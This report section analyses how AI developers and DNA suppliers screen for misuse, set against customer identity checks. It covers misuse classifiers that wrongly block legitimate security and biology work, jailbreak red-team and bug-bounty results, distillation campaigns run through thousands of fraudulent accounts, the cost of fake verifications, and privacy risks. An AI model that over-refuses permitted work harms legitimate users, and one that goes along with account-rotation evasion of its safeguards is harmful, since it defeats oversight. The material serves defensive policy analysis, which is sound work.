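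Anthropic has since relaxed some of these limits. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the model blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, and that any user can ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searching compiled software for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers, and it blocks more defensive work than the less capable Opus 5.

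Biologists have had less relief. Even after the August update, Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company's examples show why legitimate research is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

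A user who thinks a classifier has made a mistake can send feedback from Anthropic's coding tool, click a thumbs-down button on the weaker model's answer, or fill in an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic's post describes these reports as a way to improve the classifiers, which helps future users but doesn't guarantee that someone with a deadline will get an answer from the stronger model. Applying for a verified tier is more useful for a professional. Anthropic keeps the safeguards on for general users and invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the less restricted version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

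### How the classifiers held up under attack

Developers pay outside testers to try to get past their safeguards, and most fear a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets a model to give most of the harmful answers in a subject.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to jailbreak the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and made roughly 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak that met the study's standard. To meet it, a jailbreak had to produce answers to all eight test questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks in an earlier version, but this took considerable effort.

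Fable 5's first public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But Anthropic also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. According to Fable 5.1's system card, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working attack from the model alone. An automated attacker from another company, Gray Swan, obtained useful information on two of 200 sensitive questions.

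These results are good evidence that getting past the classifiers takes skill and time. They don't measure the false-negative rate for real attackers, who may work longer than 74 hours and don't report what they find. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

An attacker can also use a model with weaker safeguards. No model with downloadable weights refused half of *BioTIER*'s dangerous questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that such models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are free. This conclusion is a little too pessimistic about the most dangerous abilities, since a four-month delay gives defenders time to prepare.

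### Screening that ignores the customer's name

Classifiers can't enforce a rule that depends on who the customer is. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had software that could score every request for signs of hacking but no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

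A request classifier doesn't consider identity, which is also its main strength. It gives a dangerous question the same score whether the account belongs to a professor, a front company or a fake person. A forged passport therefore doesn't help an attacker unless the developer relaxes the classifier for users who have shown a passport.

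## What cheap false identities do to each approach

Cheap false identities let a banned customer return under another name and can lead a seller to approve someone who is not what they appear to be. The damage depends on the kind of false identity.

### Four kinds of false customer

An invented identity belongs to no real person, so checking with the issuer reveals that it is false. It may still pass a check against an indirect source, such as a credit bureau, if it includes enough real details.

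A stolen identity belongs to a real person, so the record matches, but the owner may eventually notice and complain.

Some people lend or sell their own identities. They can then show their face, answer a video call and open the letter that the provider posts to their home. Because no identity was stolen, there is no victim to complain. Customers can also simply share accounts. In a joint advisory, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), describe how Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

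A front organisation is a real, registered body that hides who controls it or what it is for. Its documents are genuine, and some of its staff may not know what they are working for.

### Why strangers are hard to count

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined networks of computers that store files or do calculations for one another without a central manager. These networks protect themselves by giving the same job to several participants, which doesn't help if those participants are all one machine using different names. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack and showed that a network with no central manager cannot realistically prevent it.

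The argument assumes conditions that favor the defenders, in which every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. Even then, without a trusted authority, a participant can find out whether two strangers are really two separate entities only by testing them itself or by relying on participants it has already accepted.

A test might be a puzzle that takes a computer a certain time to solve and is easy enough for the weakest honest machine. An attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can solve ρ puzzles in the time allowed and pass as ρ participants, so a server 1,000 times as powerful as an old laptop counts as 1,000 laptops. The participant running the test must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another, each under a new name, without limit.

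Vouching has a similar weakness. Suppose the network accepts any newcomer for whom *q* existing participants vouch. An attacker who controls *q* accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of new ones. If honest participants test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with a single weak machine can obtain one identity from each group of *q* honest participants by presenting a different name to each group. In a network of 10,000 honest participants that requires ten vouchers, the attacker can obtain 1,000 identities this way.

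Many sign-up checks, such as a phone code or a small card payment, test whether the applicant can spend a little money. The amount has to be low enough for a student to afford, so someone with a thousand times the student's budget can open a thousand accounts. The seller also can't test all customers at once, because they arrive on different days.

But the sellers of DNA, computing power and AI models, unlike Douceur's network, can consult passport offices and company registers. His result is therefore an argument for authoritative verification, provided that the authority makes sure each entity gets exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* states this condition and points out that Douceur offers no method for meeting it. Passport offices come fairly close, apart from people with two nationalities. Company registers don't attempt it, since one person may lawfully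 own fifty companies, and could then open fifty accounts with a seller that allows one per company.

Douceur also warned that a system can rely on an authority without its designers noticing. Some networks of the time identified machines by their internet addresses, so they depended on the body that allocates addresses, and a proposed privacy change threatened to undermine those networks. A seller that texts a code to every applicant likewise depends on phone companies to limit how many numbers a person can get.

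The result is about how many identities one actor can present. It does not apply to an attacker who needs only one, or to a real identity used by the wrong person.

### The copying campaigns of 2026

Much of the public evidence about false accounts at AI developers comes from attempts to copy their models by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of covertly distilling Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

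According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Accounts shared payment methods and acted in step, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the coordination harder to see |
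| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Anthropic found the campaign while it was running. When a new Claude model came out, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours |

The companies accessed Claude through services that resell it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

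These accounts had passed any checks they faced at sign-up. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it identifies as the routes fraudsters used most. In all three, customers gain something by claiming an affiliation, so the checks had been weakest where the seller relied on knowing the customer's institution.

A content classifier looking for dangerous requests would have found nothing either. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic caught the campaigns by comparing accounts for repeated prompts, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and related network addresses. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

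Detection worked, but only after millions of exchanges, and that total includes only the exchanges Anthropic found. The announcement gives no figure for honest accounts that the same methods flagged by mistake.

Later disclosures were larger. According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's AI lab had used about 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July and accuses seven Chinese companies in all. The two periods overlap, so some of the increase may come from better detection.

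When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to another group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests the companies used the same suppliers.

Moonshot's traffic shows why monitoring accounts individually is not enough. Anthropic reports that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which many students would exceed. A per-account limit low enough to stop this would also have blocked much of the legitimate use of Anthropic's models.

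### The accused companies' replies

All these account figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. The US agencies' advisory of 8 September supports Anthropic's general claim and names six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list. In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). But the US government is not neutral, because it is a party to the rivalry with China. Google has also reported attempts to copy its Gemini model, involving more than 100,000 prompts, according to The Hacker News.

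DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly or to reporters when TechInformed covered the February accusation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. They quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime and who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic's September list included SenseTime.

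China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless and described distillation as common practice, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry objected to what it called a distortion of the facts, according to Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*. These replies defend distillation in general and leave open whether the accounts were false.

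Anthropic had also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing their own users' sensitive data to Claude. China's internet regulator is investigating that claim, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites people with knowledge of the matter. The investigation alone does not show that the accusation is true.

### What a false account costs

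Online services commonly confirm a new account by texting a code to a phone, and codes for fake accounts are sold on an open market. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily prices of these codes for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The average prices below are for the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

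| Country | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. This fits Douceur's argument, since a phone number is scarcer when an authority checks who gets it. In their tests, attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another.

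At the average US price, 24,000 verifications would cost about $6,000, and at the average Japanese price about $118,000. These sums are only a rough guide, because an account with an AI developer may need more than a phone code. Neither would deter a company that could save millions on training a model, though the higher one might well deter a small-time fraudster.

Min (2025) reported for Euronews, in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*, that the lowest price was 8 cents. One year of data can't show whether false accounts are getting cheaper in the long term. Prices respond to demand, rising by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the month before national elections. They may also respond to law. In April 2025, Britain became the first European country to pass a ban on SIM farms, which hold phone cards in bulk to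 supply verification codes. When Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, suppliers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from elsewhere.

There is no comparable price index for generated documents and faces, but a NIST standard sets limits on error rates. It allows document-scanning software to accept at most one forgery in ten, which may be tolerable if a forger gets one attempt. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 22 independent attempts succeeds is about 90%, so the seller also has to notice repeated failures. Matching the applicant's face to the portrait adds little if the document itself is false.

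Live contact may still be harder to fake. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered more than 4,700 AI characters chatting with at least 25,000 people on a network of dating apps that claimed to be fully human. Anthropic reports that the operators had recruited real people to make the live video calls, about one for every three AI characters. This is only one case, and the calls were meant to reassure users rather than pass an identity check. It suggests that live calls make deception more expensive, but also that people will pose as someone else for money.

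### Which checks survive

The published tests examine these checks separately, so the comparison between them rests on reasoning. The table ranks the checks roughly by how much effectiveness they lose when false identities are cheap, starting with the least affected.

| Check | Thousands of invented identities | One borrowed real identity | One front organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request classifier | Same score for each request, but many more attempts | Same score | Same score |
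| Credential checked with its issuer | Stops nearly all of them | Can stop a thief, but not the friend of a willing lender | Accepts it |
| Account linking | Gets easier as the number grows | Has little to link | Has little to link |
| Institutional vouching | Stops them if the institution is genuine and careful | Colleagues may notice | The front can vouch for its own staff |
| Image of a document | Lets some through | Usually accepts it | Accepts it |
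| Account history | Starts again with each account | Can reveal a stolen account | Shows nothing unusual |

Request classifiers come first because they don't depend on identity. The Chinese company Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day campaign in June. More accounts could not get it past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, however. Anthropic says Zhipu also tried to copy that model's hacking skills, but gave up because of the safeguards and turned to models that its staff thought less protected.

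In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Claude is not available. It banned every account involved, with little lasting effect. The operator was back within days and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities. The classifier, by contrast, had blocked every exchange connected with the grant request. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

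Cheap accounts still weaken classifiers, because a developer can no longer limit how often an attacker tries. If the developer closes each account after ten flagged requests, a network of 20,000 accounts gets 200,000 attempts. Anthropic's paid testers made about that many attempts against its classifiers and found one serious weakness.

Classifiers also help only with content that is too dangerous for almost anyone. Three more of Anthropic's cases involved research on poxviruses, venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons. The classifiers largely let this research through, as Anthropic had designed them to. Anthropic concluded that software cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology skills is through programmes for trusted users. Classifiers withstand false identities best, but Anthropic wants to verify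 identities to cover the work they let through.

Checking a credential with its issuer is the strongest defence against large numbers of false accounts. If a seller allows one account per passport, a network of 24,000 accounts needs 24,000 people who cooperate or whose passports have been stolen. Even NIST's lowest assurance level is meant to limit mass automated sign-ups. But a check at sign-up does not protect an account from later theft. In one case in Anthropic's report, criminals broke into a company with a genuine account, took the secret key that its software used to reach an AI model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Passkeys make it harder to steal a person's login, but software keys need their own protection.

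Unlike most approaches, account linking works better as an attacker adds accounts, because each one is another chance to reuse a payment card, an address or a phrase. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, and it can require the holder of a suspicious account to prove their identity. The NSA, CISA and FBI want companies to compare activity across model developers, cloud providers and resellers, because firms that copy AI models deliberately spread their work across them.

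Linking accounts can wrongly group honest people whose activity looks similar. Two hundred students who give a model the same assignment on the same evening from one campus network share an address, a time and nearly the same prompt. Linking is also much less useful against misuse other than copying a model. A company that wants training data needs millions of answers and therefore many accounts, while someone who wants help with one dangerous experiment may need only one account, leaving nothing to link.

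If any existing customer could vouch for a newcomer, Douceur's result would apply almost directly, and a few false accounts could admit an unlimited number of others. A seller can avoid this by accepting only recognised universities, since an attacker can't create a hundred established universities. But the seller then depends on how carefully each university controls its email addresses and staff lists, and Anthropic's trouble with educational accounts suggests that an academic affiliation can be a weak signal.

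Cheap false identities weaken checks on account history most, because a new account has no history. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows, but a legitimate business that has just signed up to process its archive would do the same.

The agencies also advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers, so that the copies are worth less. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer unknowingly gets worse answers, as with Fable 5's hidden safeguards.

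### When the register is right and the customer is still false

Better records would expose more invented identities, but they would help much less against borrowed ones and fronts. Even with an error-free company register, a DNA supplier could confirm only that a company exists and that its director is who she says she is. If a criminal pays her to place orders on his behalf, she has a reason not to report it.

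MiniMax may have done something similar. According to Anthropic, it used a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax to set up a service that resells AI access. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect training data. A company register could confirm only that the shell company exists. Someone had to examine the service's choice of products to notice that it was odd.

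An intermediary may not need to lie, as the rentals of restricted chips showed. A seller can make front companies more expensive by asking for things that take time to build, such as past publications, several years of accounts or an existing relationship with a bank. These requirements also exclude honest newcomers, and a patient attacker can buy an old company instead of founding one. The expense discourages attackers mainly when they need many fronts. MiniMax's copying took more than 13 million exchanges, but somebody ordering DNA needs only one company that looks respectable until the order is delivered.

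## Privacy: what each approach collects and keeps

Authoritative verification collects names, ID scans, face images and proof of employment, usually once, when a customer signs up or asks for something sensitive. The seller has to protect every extra document it demands to expose front companies, since a thief can use a stolen passport scan to impersonate its owner. Learned detection collects customers' questions, orders and computing jobs for as long as they remain customers. Someone who steals a year of these records may learn what a drug company is developing or what a patient fears.

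| What the seller collects | Who holds it | How long | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID scans, selfies, proof of employment | The seller or a verification company it hires | Varies: some delete scans after the check, others keep them for months | Courts and police |
| DNA orders and messages with customers, under the US policy | The supplier | At least eight years | Federal authorities, for flagged orders |
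| Requests sent to OpenAI's models through its API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days by default | Courts and police |
| Requests sent to Anthropic's most capable models | Anthropic, or the cloud company that offers the model | At least 30 days by default | Courts and police |

The 30-day figures come from OpenAI's developer documentation and Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Both companies keep data longer if the law requires it, and a court can create that requirement at short notice. In May 2025 a US judge hearing news publishers' copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and didn't affect API customers whose requests OpenAI had agreed not to store.

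### When identity documents leak

The largest recent leak came from checks made in person. IDScan, a Louisiana company, provides software that car rental firms, cannabis shops and entertainment venues use to scan driving licences. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported on 1 September that a criminal service was selling more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian licences. It linked the scans to IDScan. Krebs found a scan of his own licence among them, dated to a trip in June 2025.

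IDScan later estimated that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people and that the intruders had access from 1 April to 2 September 2026 (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). The two totals may count different things, since one person's licence can be scanned many times, but the company hasn't explained its estimate. If its dates are right, IDScan still held Krebs's scan at least nine months after he rented a car. Caesars Entertainment, which IDScan listed as a client, says it stopped using the company in February 2025 and never authorised it to retain data.

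Documents held for online checks have leaked too. Hackers took 13,000 verification photos and ID images from Tea, a dating safety app for women, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers post verification and ID photos from women’s safety app Tea*. Paganini (2026) reports in *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* that about 70,000 government IDs leaked from a support contractor of the chat service Discord. Barrientos reports in *1 Billion Identity Records Exposed in AI Verification Data Leak* that IDMerit, which checks customers for banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, left a billion records from 26 countries in an unprotected database for 99 days. That figure counts all the exposed records, whether or not anyone copied them.

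The Discord leak happened even though the company said it deleted ID scans after checking them. Biometric Update's *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach* points out that the leak affected only people who had shared information with the support or safety teams. Some were appealing a decision about their age, so the appeals process kept documents that the main check would have deleted. A DNA supplier or AI developer that lets honest customers contest a refusal will face the same problem, because reviewers need evidence to examine.

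Paganini's article reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software and so benefits from alarm about such leaks, counted 88 incidents since 2011 in which data collected to check identity or age was leaked, left exposed or sold. In 41 of them, the data included identity documents, selfies or fingerprints, which are harder to replace than a password. Some incidents were much less serious. Persona, which ran the identity check for the OpenAI customer who was locked out, is listed for exposing part of its website's configuration.

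These leaks also weaken verification, because the details on a stolen scan will match the issuer's record. Peter Van Valkenburgh, who runs the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, argues in Gizmodo's *Identity verification is broken* that society should do far less KYC. His argument is good for routine purchases, where a seller gains little from knowing the buyer's name. It is weaker for a sequence of concern, because a supplier that kept no records would have nothing to show investigators after an attack. But a seller can often delete the scan and keep only a record of which document it checked, when, and with what result.

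### What model developers keep for safety monitoring

By default, OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse can include API customers' prompts, the model's replies and classifier results. Approved customers can choose *zero data retention*, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law. The option has never covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

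Under zero retention, classifiers can still check each request, but nobody can later compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, so the company stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for instance, the software flags it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

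Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept this, because their rules restrict who may hold or read client information. Both companies responded with systems that keep the history but change who controls it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced Private Safety Processing in August. The customer stores its requests itself, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across the requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem.

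Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which the company developed with more than 100 customers and announced on 1 September. Alerts go to the customer's own security staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, the company lets some eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention.

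These systems protect a bank's secrets well, and a bank wants to know if an employee is misusing its account. But if the customer is a front company, Anthropic's alert goes to the people responsible for the misuse. OpenAI receives a signal and can act on it, but its staff can't read the requests to find out whether the flagged customer is an attacker or a virologist. The customer may offer evidence, and an honest customer has more reason to. Both systems therefore work best with customers that the developer has other reasons to trust.

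OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can keep the requests its classifiers flag and let staff read them. It must first notify the customer in writing, which protects honest companies but also warns dishonest ones.

### Stricter monitoring for the most permissive models

Verified customers can face more monitoring, even though the developer knows who they are. In April 2026, OpenAI warned that access to its models that refuse the fewest hacking requests might come with limits on uses it can't see, including zero data retention. It was most concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it knows less about the user and the purpose.

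Approval for Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, doesn't include zero retention. OpenAI advises GPT-6 Cyber customers whose projects use zero retention to check that Private Safety Processing is set up, which implies that the model won't work for those projects without it. OpenAI's reasoning is sound, because a series of requests may reveal a purpose that an identity check can't.

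But defenders give up more privacy than other customers as a result. A security tester's requests may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, which would be valuable to a thief. A large firm can keep these requests on its own servers, but an individual researcher with Daybreak Blue on a consumer plan can't, and has also given OpenAI proof of identity.

### DNA orders as trade secrets

A DNA order can reveal the sequence of an unpatented drug or of an enzyme that a company spent years improving, and a competitor who obtained the sequence could make the same molecule. Some laboratories buy benchtop synthesisers partly so that no supplier sees their sequences.

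Screening creates a further risk if suppliers send their orders to an outside service, because the service learns what many companies are working on. If the service instead gives every supplier its list of dangerous sequences, an attacker who obtains the list will know which dangerous sequences are missing from it. SecureDNA, the Swiss screening service, set out to keep both the orders and the list secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a design in which the supplier's software scrambles short pieces of the order with the help of several separate servers, none of which can see the sequence. The system then looks for identical entries in a database that holds only scrambled versions of dangerous sequences.

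The supplier learns whether the order matches the database. The database operator learns the length of a harmless order, and perhaps that it shares a piece with another customer's order, but can't read the order itself. No single server has the whole key, so a thief would have to break into several within a short period to unscramble anything.

The design hides the order from the screening service, but the supplier still sees the sequence because it has to make it. Customers get the most protection on benchtop machines, where no supplier sees the order. Keeping the list secret was also mostly a plan when the paper appeared in 2024, since every entry then came from a publicly known hazard and the system told the supplier which one had matched. A list with secret entries would be harder to evade, but a scientist whose order matched one couldn't see or contest the reason.

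The SecureDNA team tested its own system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The system would have refused about 0.4% of the genes. Every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so none was refused by chance, though many were probably for legitimate research. The test shows only that privacy need not make the matching less accurate.

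To let such research through, SecureDNA proposes a digital token in which a biosafety officer certifies which pathogens a laboratory may work with. A researcher submits the token with an order and confirms their identity, for example with a physical security key. When the system approves an exempted order, it notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. The token could spare the supplier from collecting new documents for every order, though it doesn't make the customer anonymous.

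### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Someone entering a cannabis shop needs to prove only that they are old enough, but a scan of their licence also records their name, address and face. A signed digital licence can avoid this. The licensing office signs a set of sealed facts, such as the holder's name, date of birth and whether they are over 21, and the holder keeps them on a phone. The phone reveals only the fact the shop needs. The shop checks the office's signature and, if it stores anything, stores only that fact.

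If the phone shows the same signature to two shops, the shops can work out that they served the same person. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by convincing the shop that the phone holds a valid signature without revealing it. Google added such proofs of age to its wallet app in 2025.

More than a dozen US states now issue digital driving licences. EU law gives every member state until the end of 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, from which people can share selected facts, and Italy has offered a national version since 2024. Banks and some other businesses will have to accept the EU wallets from late 2027. These digital IDs have not yet replaced the identity checks covered in this report. Under OpenAI's published requirements, for instance, customers still photograph an original ID.

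A personhood credential would reveal even less. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed it in 2024 in *Personhood credentials*. A trusted issuer would give each person one credential, which would prove to a website that its holder is a real person without identifying them. The holder would have a different pseudonym on each site, so sites couldn't combine their records, but anyone a site had banned would still have the same pseudonym there if they returned. A site could therefore stop one person from opening a thousand accounts without learning their name.

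It remains mostly a proposal. The nearest thing in wide use is World ID, which gives a credential to people who let a device scan their irises. Privacy regulators in Spain and Hong Kong ordered its operator to stop collecting such data in 2024. A system that hides people's names from websites can therefore still cause a dispute over the data it collects when they sign up.

With these credentials, an age check doesn't leave millions of licences on a server, and identities are harder to invent. Supporters sometimes say they end the conflict between privacy and security, but the credentials don't show a customer's purpose. A DNA supplier that learns only that a customer is a real adult doesn't know why that adult wants part of a toxin gene. A university could sign a credential saying that the holder works in an approved laboratory, but the supplier would then rely on the university's care, as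 with any other vouching. Checks of publications or sanctions lists usually need a name.

The credentials don't replace detection, because the seller still has to examine the request, and its content may identify the customer. For example, a programmer who logs in under a pseudonym but pastes in an employer's code reveals who the employer is.

Pseudonyms can also make misuse harder to trace. Verification is justified partly as a deterrent, but a customer whose pseudonym nobody can connect to a person risks little more than losing the account. A system can let the issuer or a court reveal the name behind a pseudonym, but then someone could identify every customer. The SecureDNA team suggests a compromise for DNA orders, in which suppliers keep encrypted records and several trusted parties hold the keys, which they would release only after a catastrophe. Customers' privacy would then depend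 on those parties refusing all other requests, including those from governments.

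## Using both: the order of the checks and the evidence for combining them

Every kind of seller covered so far does some customer verification and some misuse detection. They differ in which comes first and whether one check can overrule the other, and these choices determine which honest customers the checks burden.

### Three ways to arrange the checks

Banks verify every customer and then monitor their activity. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an American consumer-credit business that handled about 100 customer checks a day. Before it automated the work, the median check took two to three days. The information a bank collects in these checks helps it interpret later alerts, since a $30,000 transfer from abroad looks odd for a nurse but ordinary for an importer. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), an analyst decides whether the activity behind each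 automatic alert has an innocent explanation, needs watching or deserves a full investigation. The analyst can look up the customer's industry, owners and earlier alerts.

This arrangement can burden honest customers twice, because all of them go through the check and some later have their accounts frozen by mistake. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* warns that monitoring can also unfairly burden vulnerable groups. It recommends that a person review every decision that goes against a customer, and that companies compare error rates for rural and urban users.

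DNA suppliers flag orders first and then verify the customers. Only the few who order a sequence of concern face the closer check, so the total burden is small, but the same virologists may face it with every order. Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, want the EU to standardise what suppliers do after a match, with four possible responses: accept the order, ask for more information, refuse the order, or refer it to the authorities. They expect fixed steps to discourage suppliers from refusing orders just to be safe.

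AI developers loosen their misuse classifiers for verified users. Someone who asks for recipes or help with a spreadsheet notices neither check. A security tester has to accept frequent refusals or submit identity documents, and one who works alone may not qualify for the most permissive tier even after submitting them.

Verifying a customer can override a flag in both DNA synthesis and AI, but the check happens at different times. A DNA reviewer sees the order and can ask whether the laboratory needs that sequence. An AI developer approves the customer before seeing the requests that the approval will cover. An impostor who gets past a DNA reviewer obtains one order, while an impostor in a permissive AI tier can keep making requests until the developer notices.

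### What a second check does to the numbers

In the earlier example, a developer received 1,000,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and its classifier flagged 9.5 of the harmful requests and about 10,000 honest ones. Suppose the developer asks everyone it flags to prove their identity and purpose, and this second check clears 99% of the honest requests and stops 80% of the harmful ones. About 100 honest requests and 7.6 harmful ones stay blocked. Precision rises from 0.09% to about 7%, but sensitivity falls from 95% to 76% because the second check clears 1.9 harmful requests that the classifier had caught.

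If attackers use a borrowed identity or a respectable front company, verification might stop only 20% of them. The developer then blocks 1.9 harmful requests, with a precision of about 2%. That is still about twenty times the classifier's precision on its own, even though the developer lets through four out of five harmful requests that the classifier caught. Precision alone is therefore a poor way to judge a combined system.

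A developer could also block anyone who fails either check, which catches more attackers and stops many more honest people:

| Rule | Harmful requests stopped, out of 10 | The same, with prepared impostors | Honest requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block whatever the classifier flags | 9.5 | 9.5 | About 10,000 |
| Block a flagged request only if the customer also fails verification | 7.6 | 1.9 | About 100 |
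| Block if the customer fails either check | 9.9 | 9.6 | About 19,900 |

The order of the checks doesn't change these totals, but it changes the amount of work. A developer that verifies first has to check every customer, while one that flags first has at most 10,000 flags to follow up. At the costs Acelas and colleagues measured for screening DNA customers, 10,000 checks would cost about $12,000 with AI help or $140,000 by hand. Saving each customer's result would reduce that cost. If 500 biologists cause 20 flags each, the developer needs only 500 checks. This is a practical argument for access tiers, though a saved approval would also cover a thief who later takes over the account.

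The percentages for the second check are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. An attacker who prepares a convincing identity probably also words requests carefully, so real results could be worse. Many of the 100 honest people who stay blocked would be people without an institutional affiliation, since a university virologist could usually clear herself.

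### Three published designs

The most complete proposal for biology comes from Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*. It concerns AI tools that design proteins and genomes, and has three tiers:

1. A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms their identity, role and purpose. The tool's host accepts applications only from institutions it trusts, and refuses anyone on government exclusion lists.
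2. Software compares the tool's outputs with known pathogens and dangerous functions. If an output looks dangerous and the researcher's stated purpose doesn't explain it, the host can hold it for review.
3. The host watches each account over time for behaviour that doesn't fit the stated purpose. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

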